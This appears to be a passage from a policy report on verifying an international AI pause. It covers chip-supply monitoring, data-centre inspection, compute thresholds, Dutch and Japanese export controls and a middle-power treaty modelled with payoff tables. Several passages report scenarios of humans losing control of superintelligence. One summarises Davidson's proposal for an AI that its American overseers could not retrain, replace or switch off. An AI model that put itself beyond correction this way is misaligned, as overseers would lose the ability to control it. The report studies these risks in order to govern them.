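An AI chip has one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. A packaging plant joins the parts, and another company builds the finished chips into servers. Under MIRI's draft treaty, monitors would follow every stage, from making the memory and logic dies to installing the chips in a registered data centre. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members would give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, so that inspectors could watch.

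In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring chip production is feasible because there are few factories. Most AI chips come from one family of TSMC processes, which probably only two or three plants can run. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including SK Hynix and Samsung, which are both South Korean. AI chips have large memory and specialised circuits, so monitors could tell them from the phone chips made in the same plants. They also conclude that tracking chips from the factory onwards works better than searching for secret data centres later.

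Comparing South Korean and Taiwanese records could reveal missing high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which nobody would notice if either government withheld its records. Suppose South Korean factories report shipping 8 million stacks of HBM, and Taiwanese plants report packaging 900,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use eight stacks each according to Epoch AI. Those chips account for 7.2 million stacks. The remaining 800,000 stacks would be enough for 100,000 more Blackwells, and someone would have to account for them.

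Dutch and Japanese help could make secret production of advanced chips easier to detect, because a country attempting it would need lithography machines. Knowing who bought those machines wouldn't tell inspectors where a particular chip is. Japan supplies other essential equipment, through companies such as Tokyo Electron and Nikon, and many of the materials. The anonymous *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization* puts Japanese firms' market share at 55% for silicon wafers and 70% for photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that chipmakers print on. The figures are undated and may be off, but Japan is well known as a major supplier of both materials.

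Monitoring only new production would miss the chips already in use. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.) Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to add 23 million in 2026, so the older chips will soon be a minority. Scher and colleagues still want to find them, because a secret project depends on how many chips it has, not on their share of the world's total.

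### Registering the large clusters

A data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. To find smaller sites, inspectors would depend on the host government, which can make owners register, demand sales records from distributors, question technicians and send in the police.

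Malaysia is far from having such a register. In March 2025 its trade minister said that Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025). Taiwan exported nearly $1.9 billion of computer systems to Malaysia that month, 366% more than a year earlier, Tom's Hardware reported. In December 2026 the Malaysian government was still asking Washington who the buyers were. Epoch AI found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion leaving.

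Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government could order them to report their data centres abroad, which would make part of verification easier. It has less power over G42, the Emirati state-backed company that probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE, although it can block G42 from buying more.

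### Inspecting data centres and checking the work

The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any registered cluster from an international airport within 12 hours. Inspection on this scale has a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. The host government would still have to issue the visas and make the operator let the inspectors in.

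An inspector standing next to a server can't see what it is computing. Most of the chips would have legitimate work to do, such as running existing models for customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) and the MIRI draft describe checks that could work together roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares what jobs the cluster is running.
2. Sensors record how much power the chips draw, and taps on the network cables copy a random sample of the data passing between servers.
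3. Inspectors rerun some of the declared jobs and compare the results with the recordings.
4. If inspectors can't get enough assurance, the operator switches the chips off.

Training also requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow network connections, which would let a cluster serve customers but make it nearly useless for training a large model.

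Each side would have to trust the recording equipment. A Chinese operator would suspect an American device of copying its models, and American inspectors would suspect a Chinese device of concealing activity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that records a cluster's traffic in a way both sides can trust, but the design is still only schematic. Alternatively, the chip could certify its own work through a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the methods that still need research before a regulator could rely on them.

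A pause that began soon would rely on inspectors inside data centres, which would give host governments more influence than they would have later. If chips could one day be monitored reliably from a distance, far fewer inspectors would need permission from those governments to enter.

Checks on how chips are used matter even where the chip register is accurate. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia chips in local data centres, and planned to take the models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune (2025). Even a perfect register would not have revealed the training, because the chips never moved.

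The United Arab Emirates presents a different difficulty, because protecting its data centres from attack would make them harder to inspect. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres there in March 2026. By September the government was reworking its plan for a single five-gigawatt campus into a network of smaller sites, with underground facilities and air defences, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The new plan is sensible protection against missiles, but it would also mean more buildings to inspect, less for satellites to see, and a good military reason to keep foreigners out.

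### How many chips a forbidden run would take

Suppose a pause forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, a limit ten times higher than PauseAI's. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a training run might get about 40% of that, or 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. The smallest forbidden run would then need

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds.

The run would take about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or about 13,000 with 8-bit arithmetic and the more optimistic efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume.

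Some countries without a frontier developer have, or will soon have, much more than this. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts should contain about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts of AI capacity to go live* (2025). Each has more than twice the computing power of an H100, so together they could finish the run in about two weeks. They were due to come online in 2026, but it is unclear how far construction has got. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects about 2 million H100-equivalents at the site in early 2028, which could in theory finish the run in a day and a half.

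Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, is a more worrying case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could locate only about 86,000, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Nobody has proved where the others went. The unlocated processors amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three of these runs at once.

If countries other than the United States and China hold about 18% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they have 3.6 million, enough for over 100 such runs at once. Most of these chips are in use or scattered among many sites, and American companies own a lot of them, but inspecting only data centres in the United States and China would still leave a large gap in a pause.

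A cheat could use fewer chips by training for longer or using better algorithms. The table gives the number of H100s needed to match the example model if the compute required falls by a factor of three each year, the trend Scher and colleagues use.

| Length of run | Today's algorithms | After two years of progress | After four years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,000 | 3,600 | 400 |
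| 180 days | 16,000 | 1,800 | 200 |
| One year | 7,900 | 880 | 100 |

A year-long training run with today's algorithms already needs slightly fewer chips than the smallest number an intelligence agency could probably detect. After four years of algorithmic progress, an equivalent run would need about 100 chips, which a university could own, and it would be legal because it would use only about 10^24 FLOP.

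The parties would therefore have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more countries into the inspection system. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a 90-day training run takes only about 320 H100s, so that treaty has to cover universities. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on a few dozen large hosts and companies.

### The Dutch and Japanese export controls

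The Netherlands and Japan have already used their place in the chip supply chain against China, under American pressure. In 2019 the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to a Chinese customer, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML has never shipped one to China.

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands followed in 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands restricted some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older technology that prints coarser patterns. In January 2024 ASML told investors that it did not expect to get licences to sell its most advanced DUV models to China that year, and that the restrictions would cost it 10–15% of its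 Chinese equipment sales, according to Mint's *US-China tech war*.

These controls slowed China down but left large gaps. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026 and now run over 300 of them. They can make Huawei's AI chips by exposing each silicon wafer several times, though this costs more and produces more waste. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Dutch and Japanese companies still service machines in advanced Chinese factories, which their American competitors are not allowed to do.

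Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to end this difference. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, including on servicing. If they didn't, the US government could apply its own rules to foreign machines that contain American technology. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would stop sales of immersion DUV machines, including Nikon's, to anyone in China.

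The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, lobbied in Washington in June and said that controls must come about "on a voluntary basis", according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. In November the Netherlands formally rejected the bill. ASML's finance chief warned that a full ban on servicing could cut the company's revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 2 December the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise" beside President Macron, who asked Europe to show solidarity. The bill had not become law by that date. *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies' expense*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports the remarks, citing Reuters.

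So far, Washington seems mostly able to direct this leverage. It chose the target, and its allies generally followed some time later. But they have kept servicing the machines against its wishes. Ending that service may be the quickest way to hurt Chinese chipmaking, because factories' output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. The Dutch can delay and weaken American policy, at least until Congress overrides them.

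Neither country has used its machines to change what American AI developers do. A Dutch embargo on TSMC or on American factories would invite the retaliation that Leicht expects. It would also be slow to work, because existing machines would keep making chips for a while and existing chips would keep training models.

ASML now risks breaking Chinese rules by obeying American ones, because decrees Beijing adopted in 2026 punish foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If the United States and China agreed on a pause and made a joint request to the Dutch, that conflict would disappear. But the Dutch would also have no rival power to turn to if they disliked the terms, so their best leverage would be their willingness to cooperate quickly.

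### What chip tracking would miss

China makes some of its own AI chips, and only the Chinese government can let inspectors into those factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, but enough for 27 runs like the one in the example.

Huawei has depended heavily on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. South Korea's control over memory may therefore limit Chinese production more over the next few years than any further Dutch restriction on chipmaking machines would.

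Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, thinks its count of diverted chips is almost certainly too low. Monitoring each chip from the factory to its data-centre rack would make smuggling harder than it is under today's export controls, but would do little about chips that disappeared before monitoring began.

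A developer could also secretly split a training run among many groups of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. The 10^26 run would need 2,000 such groups, and someone involved would probably reveal it. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 20, plus some more to make up for slow connections between them. The draft bans research into such training methods, but inspectors can't enforce that ban by counting chips.

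Other work needs little compute, or uses it in a way that looks permitted. A few researchers can find a better algorithm with small experiments. A cluster could also pass every check for training while running existing models to research how to build better ones. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That judgement has not held up well, since a year later AI's help in building its successors was one of Amodei's main reasons for wanting a slowdown.

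To monitor restricted research, the draft relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. According to the draft, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Many of them work in Britain, Canada and France, so those governments could contribute more to monitoring it than to tracing chips.

### Which countries a pause could not do without

Taiwan and South Korea have the strongest position. If either refused to open its chip factories to inspectors, they would lose track of a large share of new AI chips within weeks, and other countries could not quickly replace the production. A refusal by the Netherlands or Japan would do little harm in the first year, because a new factory takes years to build. It would become serious if they sold chipmaking machines to someone building an unmonitored factory.

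The consent of host countries matters from the first day, but only in countries with clusters big enough for a forbidden training run. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, those countries include the UAE, once its first phase is running, and probably Malaysia. If one of them refused, Washington could partly get around this by ordering American companies to shut down their machines there. It couldn't shut down a local company's chips as easily, and it would have no way of checking them.

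A country with no chip industry and few AI chips, such as Kenya, has almost nothing to inspect. Its promise not to host AI development that moves abroad to avoid a pause would be useful, but for some years the countries that sell chips could achieve much the same thing by not selling it any. A large consumer market doesn't make a country necessary for verification either, though it may give the government leverage in other ways.

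Verification doesn't strictly need neutral inspectors either. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union inspect each other's sites for thirteen years. Inspectors from Switzerland or Japan might make a Chinese or Emirati operator less nervous, and they would add to a workforce that hardly exists yet, but the United States and China could inspect each other without them.

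If algorithms keep improving and the limit keeps falling, verification will eventually need the cooperation of nearly every country with a university computing cluster. By then, tracking chips would no longer be enough to verify a pause anywhere, including in the United States and China.

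## A middle-power agreement that does not wait for the superpowers

Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory would help verify a pause between Washington and Beijing, but the two have not agreed to one. In the meantime, the campaign groups Conjecture and ControlAI want middle powers to sign a treaty against superintelligence among themselves, restrict AI trade with everyone else, and increase the pressure until the superpowers join. Leicht considers this plan honest about what it would take but politically impossible.

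### The predicament of a middle power

The plan builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which Alex Amadori of ControlAI co-wrote. The paper models what governments would do if no international agreement prevented dangerous AI.

The model depends on AI taking over most AI research. The country whose AI is best at research would then improve its AI fastest, so its lead over other countries would keep growing. Eventually it would have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could overpower every other country. Governments that foresee this will race to get that advantage first. The race ends when one superpower wins and permanently dominates the world, humans lose control of the AI, or a superpower that sees it is losing attacks the leader while it still can.

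Middle powers can't do much alone to stop the superpowers from developing advanced AI. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay them by withholding chips or chipmaking equipment, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A country with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to define what would trigger their use, and it would have no smaller step to take first.

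The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins. For this to work, the superpower must develop superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. It must then respect its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could no longer force it to. If a government gave each of these four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones had gone well, the wager would have only about a 24% chance of success.

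Middle powers already make a milder version of this bet. Chatham House describes a strategy of committing fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. That may be sensible if AI remains an ordinary technology, because a disappointed ally can change suppliers later, which it can't do in Amadori's model.

The severity of the predicament therefore depends on whether a lead in AI would keep growing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a decisive advantage could replace a world of independent states with a hierarchy, and that a superintelligence outside human control might itself end up at the top. But nobody has observed a runaway lead yet, and Chinese developers are still close behind American ones. If progress levels off instead, the model's predictions are much less specific, though it still predicts that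 middle powers will lose diplomatic influence as American and Chinese companies automate their economies.

### What the members would do

Countries could sign the agreement without making any major sacrifices at first. It would take effect once the signatories accounted for at least 20% of both world GDP and world population. The groups chose these thresholds so that a coalition could put real pressure on the superpowers without needing one of them as a founder. Early signatories could show their willingness without provoking anyone while they were still weak.

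Once the agreement was in force, its members would accept a verification system such as the one Scher and colleagues drafted. They would also control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. The groups cite the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents for these controls. If the United States stayed out, the import restrictions would limit members' own access to American models from the start.

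The agreement would set red lines for AI research outside the verification system, with a penalty for crossing each one. Penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. If an American company started a training run beyond the second red line, all members would impose the corresponding sanctions together, so the sanctions would not surprise anyone in Washington and no single member would stand out as the one to punish.

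In extreme cases, members could treat the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and recognise each other's right to use force in self-defence.

The groups hope most of this would never be necessary. As the coalition grew, staying out would do a superpower more harm, and at some point one might join because doing so would badly hurt the other. China seems more likely to do this, since it is behind and would give up less by stopping, though it would still have to halt its own developers and let in inspectors. If it joined, American officials would see a coalition that includes China trying to cut off American AI companies, and it isn't obvious that this would make them more willing to sign.

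### Two coalitions on either side of the thresholds

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output this year at $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates, so a coalition needs a combined output of about $25.3 trillion. It also needs about 1.66 billion of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people.

The table shows one coalition that meets both thresholds and one that meets only the first. The figures for the first seven countries come from The Indian Express' *Top 10 largest economies in the world in 2026* (2026), with populations calculated from GDP per head. GDP for the other five comes from Zee News' *China, Germany Or Japan*, which uses a slightly older IMF projection. Their populations are approximate.

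| Country | GDP in 2026 ($ trillion) | Population (millions) | Coalition with India | Rich-country coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.45 | 83 | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | 4.38 | 123 | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 4.26 | 70 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 3.60 | 69 | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | 2.74 | 59 | Yes | Yes |
| India | 4.15 | 1,475 | Yes | No |
| Brazil | 2.64 | 214 | Yes | No |
| Canada | 2.42 | 42 | No | Yes |
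| Spain | 2.04 | 50 | No | Yes |
| Australia | 1.94 | 28 | No | Yes |
| South Korea | 1.93 | 52 | No | Yes |
| Netherlands | 1.41 | 18 | No | Yes |
| **Share of world GDP** | | | **21.6%** | **23.9%** |
| **Share of world population** | | | **25%** | **7%** |

The rich countries have enough GDP but are more than a billion people short. They could make up the difference with India alone, or with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico together. This gives India a strong bargaining position. But in the seven-country coalition that includes India, any member could block the agreement, because losing even Brazil would take the group below 20% of world GDP.

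If the aim is to restrict chips, the thresholds also let the wrong coalition's agreement take effect. The rich-country coalition has ASML, both big South Korean memory makers and Japan's materials and equipment, but its agreement would never take effect. The agreement would take effect for the coalition with India, which has the Japanese companies and some of ASML's German suppliers but lacks ASML and the South Korean memory makers. MIRI argues that an incomplete coalition can work if it controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Neither coalition controls all three, and neither includes Taiwan.

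A population threshold does make the agreement harder to dismiss as a club of rich countries. A third condition, such as a minimum share of the world's production of high-bandwidth memory or lithography machines, would tie its start more closely to the coalition's actual leverage. (The United States and China, incidentally, would meet both of the existing thresholds by themselves.)

### Why each country would rather that others joined

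If a coalition prevents a catastrophe, countries that never joined benefit too, but only the members bear the burden. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties and showed that those relying only on their members' self-interest often attract few countries or achieve little, particularly where cooperation would be most valuable.

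Suppose there are ten identical middle powers. When one joins the agreement, the added pressure on the superpowers is worth 1 to each of the ten, but the country that joins gives up 6. If all ten join, each gets 10 − 6 = 4, which is better than the 0 they get if none join. But any single country gives up 6 by joining and gains only 1 from its own membership, so it prefers to stay out whatever the others do.

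A participation threshold partly solves this. Suppose the agreement takes effect only when seven countries have signed, and lapses if membership falls below seven. If six have signed, the seventh gets 7 − 6 = 1 by signing and nothing otherwise, so it signs. The other three then have no reason to join, because each gets 7 without signing and would get only 2 as the eighth member. Every country would like to be one of those three, so they may all wait and never reach seven.

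Trade limits change the choice for countries outside the agreement. Suppose each member stops some of its trade with each non-member, and both countries lose 1 as a result. The table shows what a country gets from joining or staying out once the agreement is in force, depending on how many of the other nine are members.

| Other members | Join, no trade limits | Stay out, no trade limits | Join, with trade limits | Stay out, with trade limits |
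|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | −14 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | −8 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | −2 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

With trade limits, a country outside the agreement loses as much from reduced trade as it gains in safety, so its net gain is always 0. Once eight countries are in, the ninth gains by joining, and the tenth gains even more. But the limits badly hurt a small coalition, and a country that imposed them alone would lose 14. The threshold therefore has to be high enough that other countries want to join once it is met, which here means eight countries. If it were set at five, the agreement would start, but its members would be worse off than if they had stayed out.

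The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, combined the two devices. To take effect, it needed at least eleven ratifications, from countries that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. The treaty also provided for limits on trade in products such as refrigerators. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade ban worked mainly as a threat, because countries joined rather than face it.

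The Protocol is an encouraging precedent for the method but a poor one for this coalition. The United States was the largest producer of the chemicals and wanted the treaty, after its officials had estimated that the benefits to Americans would far exceed the costs even if the country acted alone. Industry also expected substitutes to become available. The agreement that Conjecture and ControlAI propose would start without the main producer, against its wishes, and with a threshold of 20% instead of two-thirds. The Protocol also relied on payments to secure cooperation. India held out until rich countries had set up a fund to help poorer ones with the costs, and it could reasonably ask for similar help in an AI agreement.

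### When retaliation breaks the coalition

No superpower tried to break up the coalition behind the ozone treaty. The Carnegie Endowment warns that both superpowers may try to thwart activism by middle powers, and this plan would give them plenty of reason to.

Suppose the United States punishes every member, through tariffs or restricted access to technology, and lifts the punishment from any country that leaves. It may also offer countries that leave a reward, such as a trade deal. With all ten countries in, each gets 4 from membership and would get 0 outside. A member therefore leaves when the punishment and the reward add up to more than 4. If the punishment is 3 and the reward is 2, staying yields 1 and leaving yields 2, so the coalition starts to break up.

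After one country leaves, membership is worth only 2 more than leaving, so it takes less pressure to make the next country leave. After two have left, membership is worth no more than leaving, and any pressure is enough. The American government would therefore need to buy off only two of the ten countries, and would presumably begin with whichever depended on it most.

Pressure works even better before the coalition is complete. A punishment of 3 wouldn't break up a coalition of ten, but it would stop a coalition of eight from growing, because the ninth country's gain of 2 from joining would become a loss of 1. A superpower that understood the plan would therefore want to punish the first signatories before the agreement gave them a way to respond, although the groups hope that countries can sign early without antagonising anyone.

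Acting together helps if the United States singles out one country, because the other nine members could each give up about 0.56 to compensate it for a loss of 5. They would all still be better off than with no agreement. If every member loses 5, sharing the losses can't reduce the average loss.

When a critic raised the danger of bilateral pressure, one of the plan's co-authors accepted that the first version hadn't dealt with it and suggested very heavy penalties for countries that defect. In the example, a penalty of 3 would mean that it takes pressure of 7, rather than 4, to make the first country leave. But a prudent government might refuse to sign an agreement with such heavy penalties for leaving. Leicht complains that the plan already has no way out, and the penalties would make that problem worse.

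The co-author's other answer was that governments must believe deeply in the danger. A country that expected to lose its independence even in the best case would be hard to tempt with a trade deal. The example supports this only if the country expects its departure to bring down the whole agreement. Suppose governments decide that the danger is twice as great, so that each country's participation is worth 2 to everyone. A member now gets 14. If it leaves and the other nine carry on, it gets 18 in safety and loses 9 in trade, which leaves it with 9. Pressure of a little over 5 is still enough to detach it, because the greater danger also makes the other members' efforts more valuable. But if the country expects the agreement to collapse when it leaves, it is comparing 14 with 0, and the pressure would have to exceed 14.

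In the coalition with India, any departure would take the group below the GDP threshold. If the agreement lapsed below that threshold, members who believed advanced AI was dangerous would be less likely to leave. But the United States could then end the agreement by pressuring just one of the seven governments into leaving. A larger coalition that could lose some members and stay above the threshold would be safer, even if each member felt a little less responsible for keeping the agreement in force.

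### Too slow for a short race

If American or Chinese leaders thought superintelligence was two to five years away, they might accept huge economic losses for a chance at permanent dominance. Conjecture and ControlAI think diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if the coalition formed early, but that even complete economic isolation could fail once a superpower believed it was close to winning. By September 2026, no country had signed anything like this agreement, and Amodei was worrying about the next 6 to 12 months. Negotiating a treaty, ratifying it and escalating through several levels of sanctions could easily take longer than that.

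The co-author replied that severe economic measures could still slow the superpowers' programmes while middle powers got more serious about military deterrence. The economic claim is plausible. Cutting off memory chips would do most of its damage in the first few years, before the superpowers could replace them, and those years matter most in a short race. Whether deterrence would work depends on what the middle powers could credibly threaten.

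Even sanctions that were not crippling could also help persuade a superpower to accept a moratorium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the choice between racing and a moratorium, and finds that a moratorium can be in a superpower's interest when the harm from losing control of superintelligence exceeds the expected benefit of supremacy. Sanctions reduce that benefit, so they would work best on a government that already took the danger fairly seriously, and might have to be very large to sway one that saw no danger.

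### Dependence on American protection and cloud services

Many of the likely members depend on the United States for their defence. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and Britain draws its nuclear missiles from a pool that it shares with the US Navy. European companies and ministries also run much of their business on American cloud services. During the June suspension, foreign users lost access only to Anthropic's two newest models. A dispute with the United States over the agreement could cut them off from email, payments and hospital records.

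Leicht thinks the plan would offend both Americans and middle-power governments just by becoming well known. He describes it as a threat to sabotage an old ally's critical digital infrastructure. That fairly describes the plan's last resort, but its first steps resemble the export controls that the United States itself uses.

Brookings agrees with Conjecture and ControlAI that dependence exposes middle powers to decisions made elsewhere, but advises them to build enough capacity to have a choice while keeping valuable partnerships. That capacity would also help them prepare for a coalition, since countries that could run their hospitals on their own computers for a year would be much harder to coerce.

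A softer approach would avoid most of the retaliation. Franklin (2026) suggests that middle powers make safety rules a condition of operating in their markets. Some proposals from October 2026 also rely on conditional market access. Franklin also suggests that middle powers use their cooler relations with Washington to draw China into cooperation on incidents and warning signs, and hopes that Chinese agreement to some safeguards would strengthen the Americans who want them too, perhaps after 2028. These measures would not stop a determined superpower, but a government could begin them without risking its alliances.

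Miotti, another co-author of the coalition plan and the head of ControlAI, has since made a case that depends less on confronting Washington. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries on an agreement. It lists export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation as responses to countries that stay outside the agreement, and leaves out force. It also counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who warn of extinction and want binding limits. This shows that the belief the coalition needs has some support in two middle powers, although lawmakers can sign a statement without having to deal with American tariffs.

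### Force, law and the risk of war

The claim of self-defence goes further than most lawyers would accept. Some states and scholars allow a country to strike before an attack arrives, but the traditional test requires a threat so immediate that it leaves no time to deliberate. That test comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain over the steamer *Caroline* in 1837. A three-month training run leaves plenty of time to deliberate. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and pleaded self-defence, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

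Conjecture and ControlAI answer that AI differs from nuclear weapons because nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, whereas a country that falls behind in automated AI research may never get another chance to act. If they are right, this is a good reason to change the law, but it doesn't show that the law already permits a strike.

A strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. The groups reply that the race is likely to cause one anyway. Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, expects a superpower that is losing the race to go well beyond sabotage, and thinks it might attack the other side's power grid, back a coup or invade. He sees nothing that would reliably stop the escalation short of nuclear war. On that view, a coalition that risks war to end the race may still reduce the total risk.

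The comparison is fair, but it depends on Amadori's confidence that an unrestrained race ends in war. It is also hard to reconcile with the earlier *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which calls nuclear red lines set by middle powers an "exceedingly shaky" deterrent. The coalition's ladder of sanctions improves on those red lines by adding smaller steps, but its top step has the same weakness. Britain, France and India could threaten an American data centre only if they were willing to risk their own destruction, and anyone who doubted their willingness would ignore the threat.

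The economic parts of the plan don't depend on the military part. A coalition that dropped the claim to use force would attract more members and frighten the superpowers less. But it would have nothing left to try if isolation failed, which is presumably why the groups kept the claim.

### Building leverage first and asking for a pause later

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, has similar fears but gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. In a 2026 plan, he expects American companies to develop superintelligence and imagines the United States producing 99% of the world's output. He is writing mainly for Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He wants them to help the United States against China and to secure continued access to frontier AI in return.

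The first stage of Davidson's plan is for countries to keep as much economic and military power as possible while AI advances. They would host data centres in exchange for guaranteed access, use AI so widely that its developers would depend on them as customers, and buy large stakes in the companies once they were listed. They would also build factories, robots and power plants, which become more valuable when AI is plentiful. Davidson thinks this might be enough by itself. Companies that sell a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of the value it creates, and most of the factories, workers and expertise that AI needs are outside the United States.

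Davidson's proposal resembles Leicht's access deals, but the threats behind it are much more severe. If Washington refused access, Davidson would have American allies turn to China and sell it their chips and chipmaking equipment instead. Later the allies would ask for "kill switches", a way to destroy American data centres if the United States broke the bargain. Davidson also wants countries with nuclear weapons to make sure they could still retaliate after an attack. Davidson accepts that selling to China is far outside what politicians would now consider.

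Davidson thinks middle powers should demand a pause only in the second stage, if the United States still seems to be heading for total dominance. He warns that Washington may refuse, since a pause has large drawbacks if the risk of losing control of AI is low. He also regards a pause as a stopgap, because somebody will build superintelligence eventually. The more lasting demand is that superintelligence should refuse to help the United States crush other countries. This would be binding only if the Americans could not retrain, replace or switch off the AI that constrained them. Davidson concedes that this could seem insane to them and would be very hard to verify.

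His order of stages makes sense for a government that mainly fears domination. That government can start at once, without waiting for India or Brazil, and each data centre or factory is useful even if the second stage never comes. But it is a bad order for a government that mainly fears losing control of AI. In the first stage, its data centres, customers and investments would speed up the development it wanted to stop, and if it had to carry out the threat to supply China, it would speed up China's development too.

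Middle powers also lose leverage by waiting, Davidson says, because the United States pulls further ahead the longer they delay the second stage. He therefore wants them to press continually for early steps, including openness about the instructions given to powerful AI systems in the American government. The same reasoning applies to a pause. South Korea's control over memory chips would give it more leverage now than after the superpowers had built their own supply, and a country that had spent five years putting American AI into every ministry would find it much harder to join an embargo.

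A government could combine parts of the two plans. It could negotiate access while keeping its essential services able to run without American AI, and require each data-centre contract to commit the site to complying with any future international limit. It could also privately discuss with India and South Korea what would make them sign. It couldn't follow both plans in full, because under one it would threaten to sell chips to China, and under the other it would refuse to sell them to anyone who keeps racing to build advanced AI.

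## Non-nuclear states and the ban on nuclear tests

Countries have helped halt work on a dangerous technology they didn't have. From the 1950s, states without nuclear weapons pushed for a ban on nuclear tests. They tried most of the methods open to middle powers now, including drafting, lobbying, research and monitoring. A test ban resembles a pause on advanced AI because it leaves existing weapons alone but makes better ones harder to develop.

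### Fallout and the first halt

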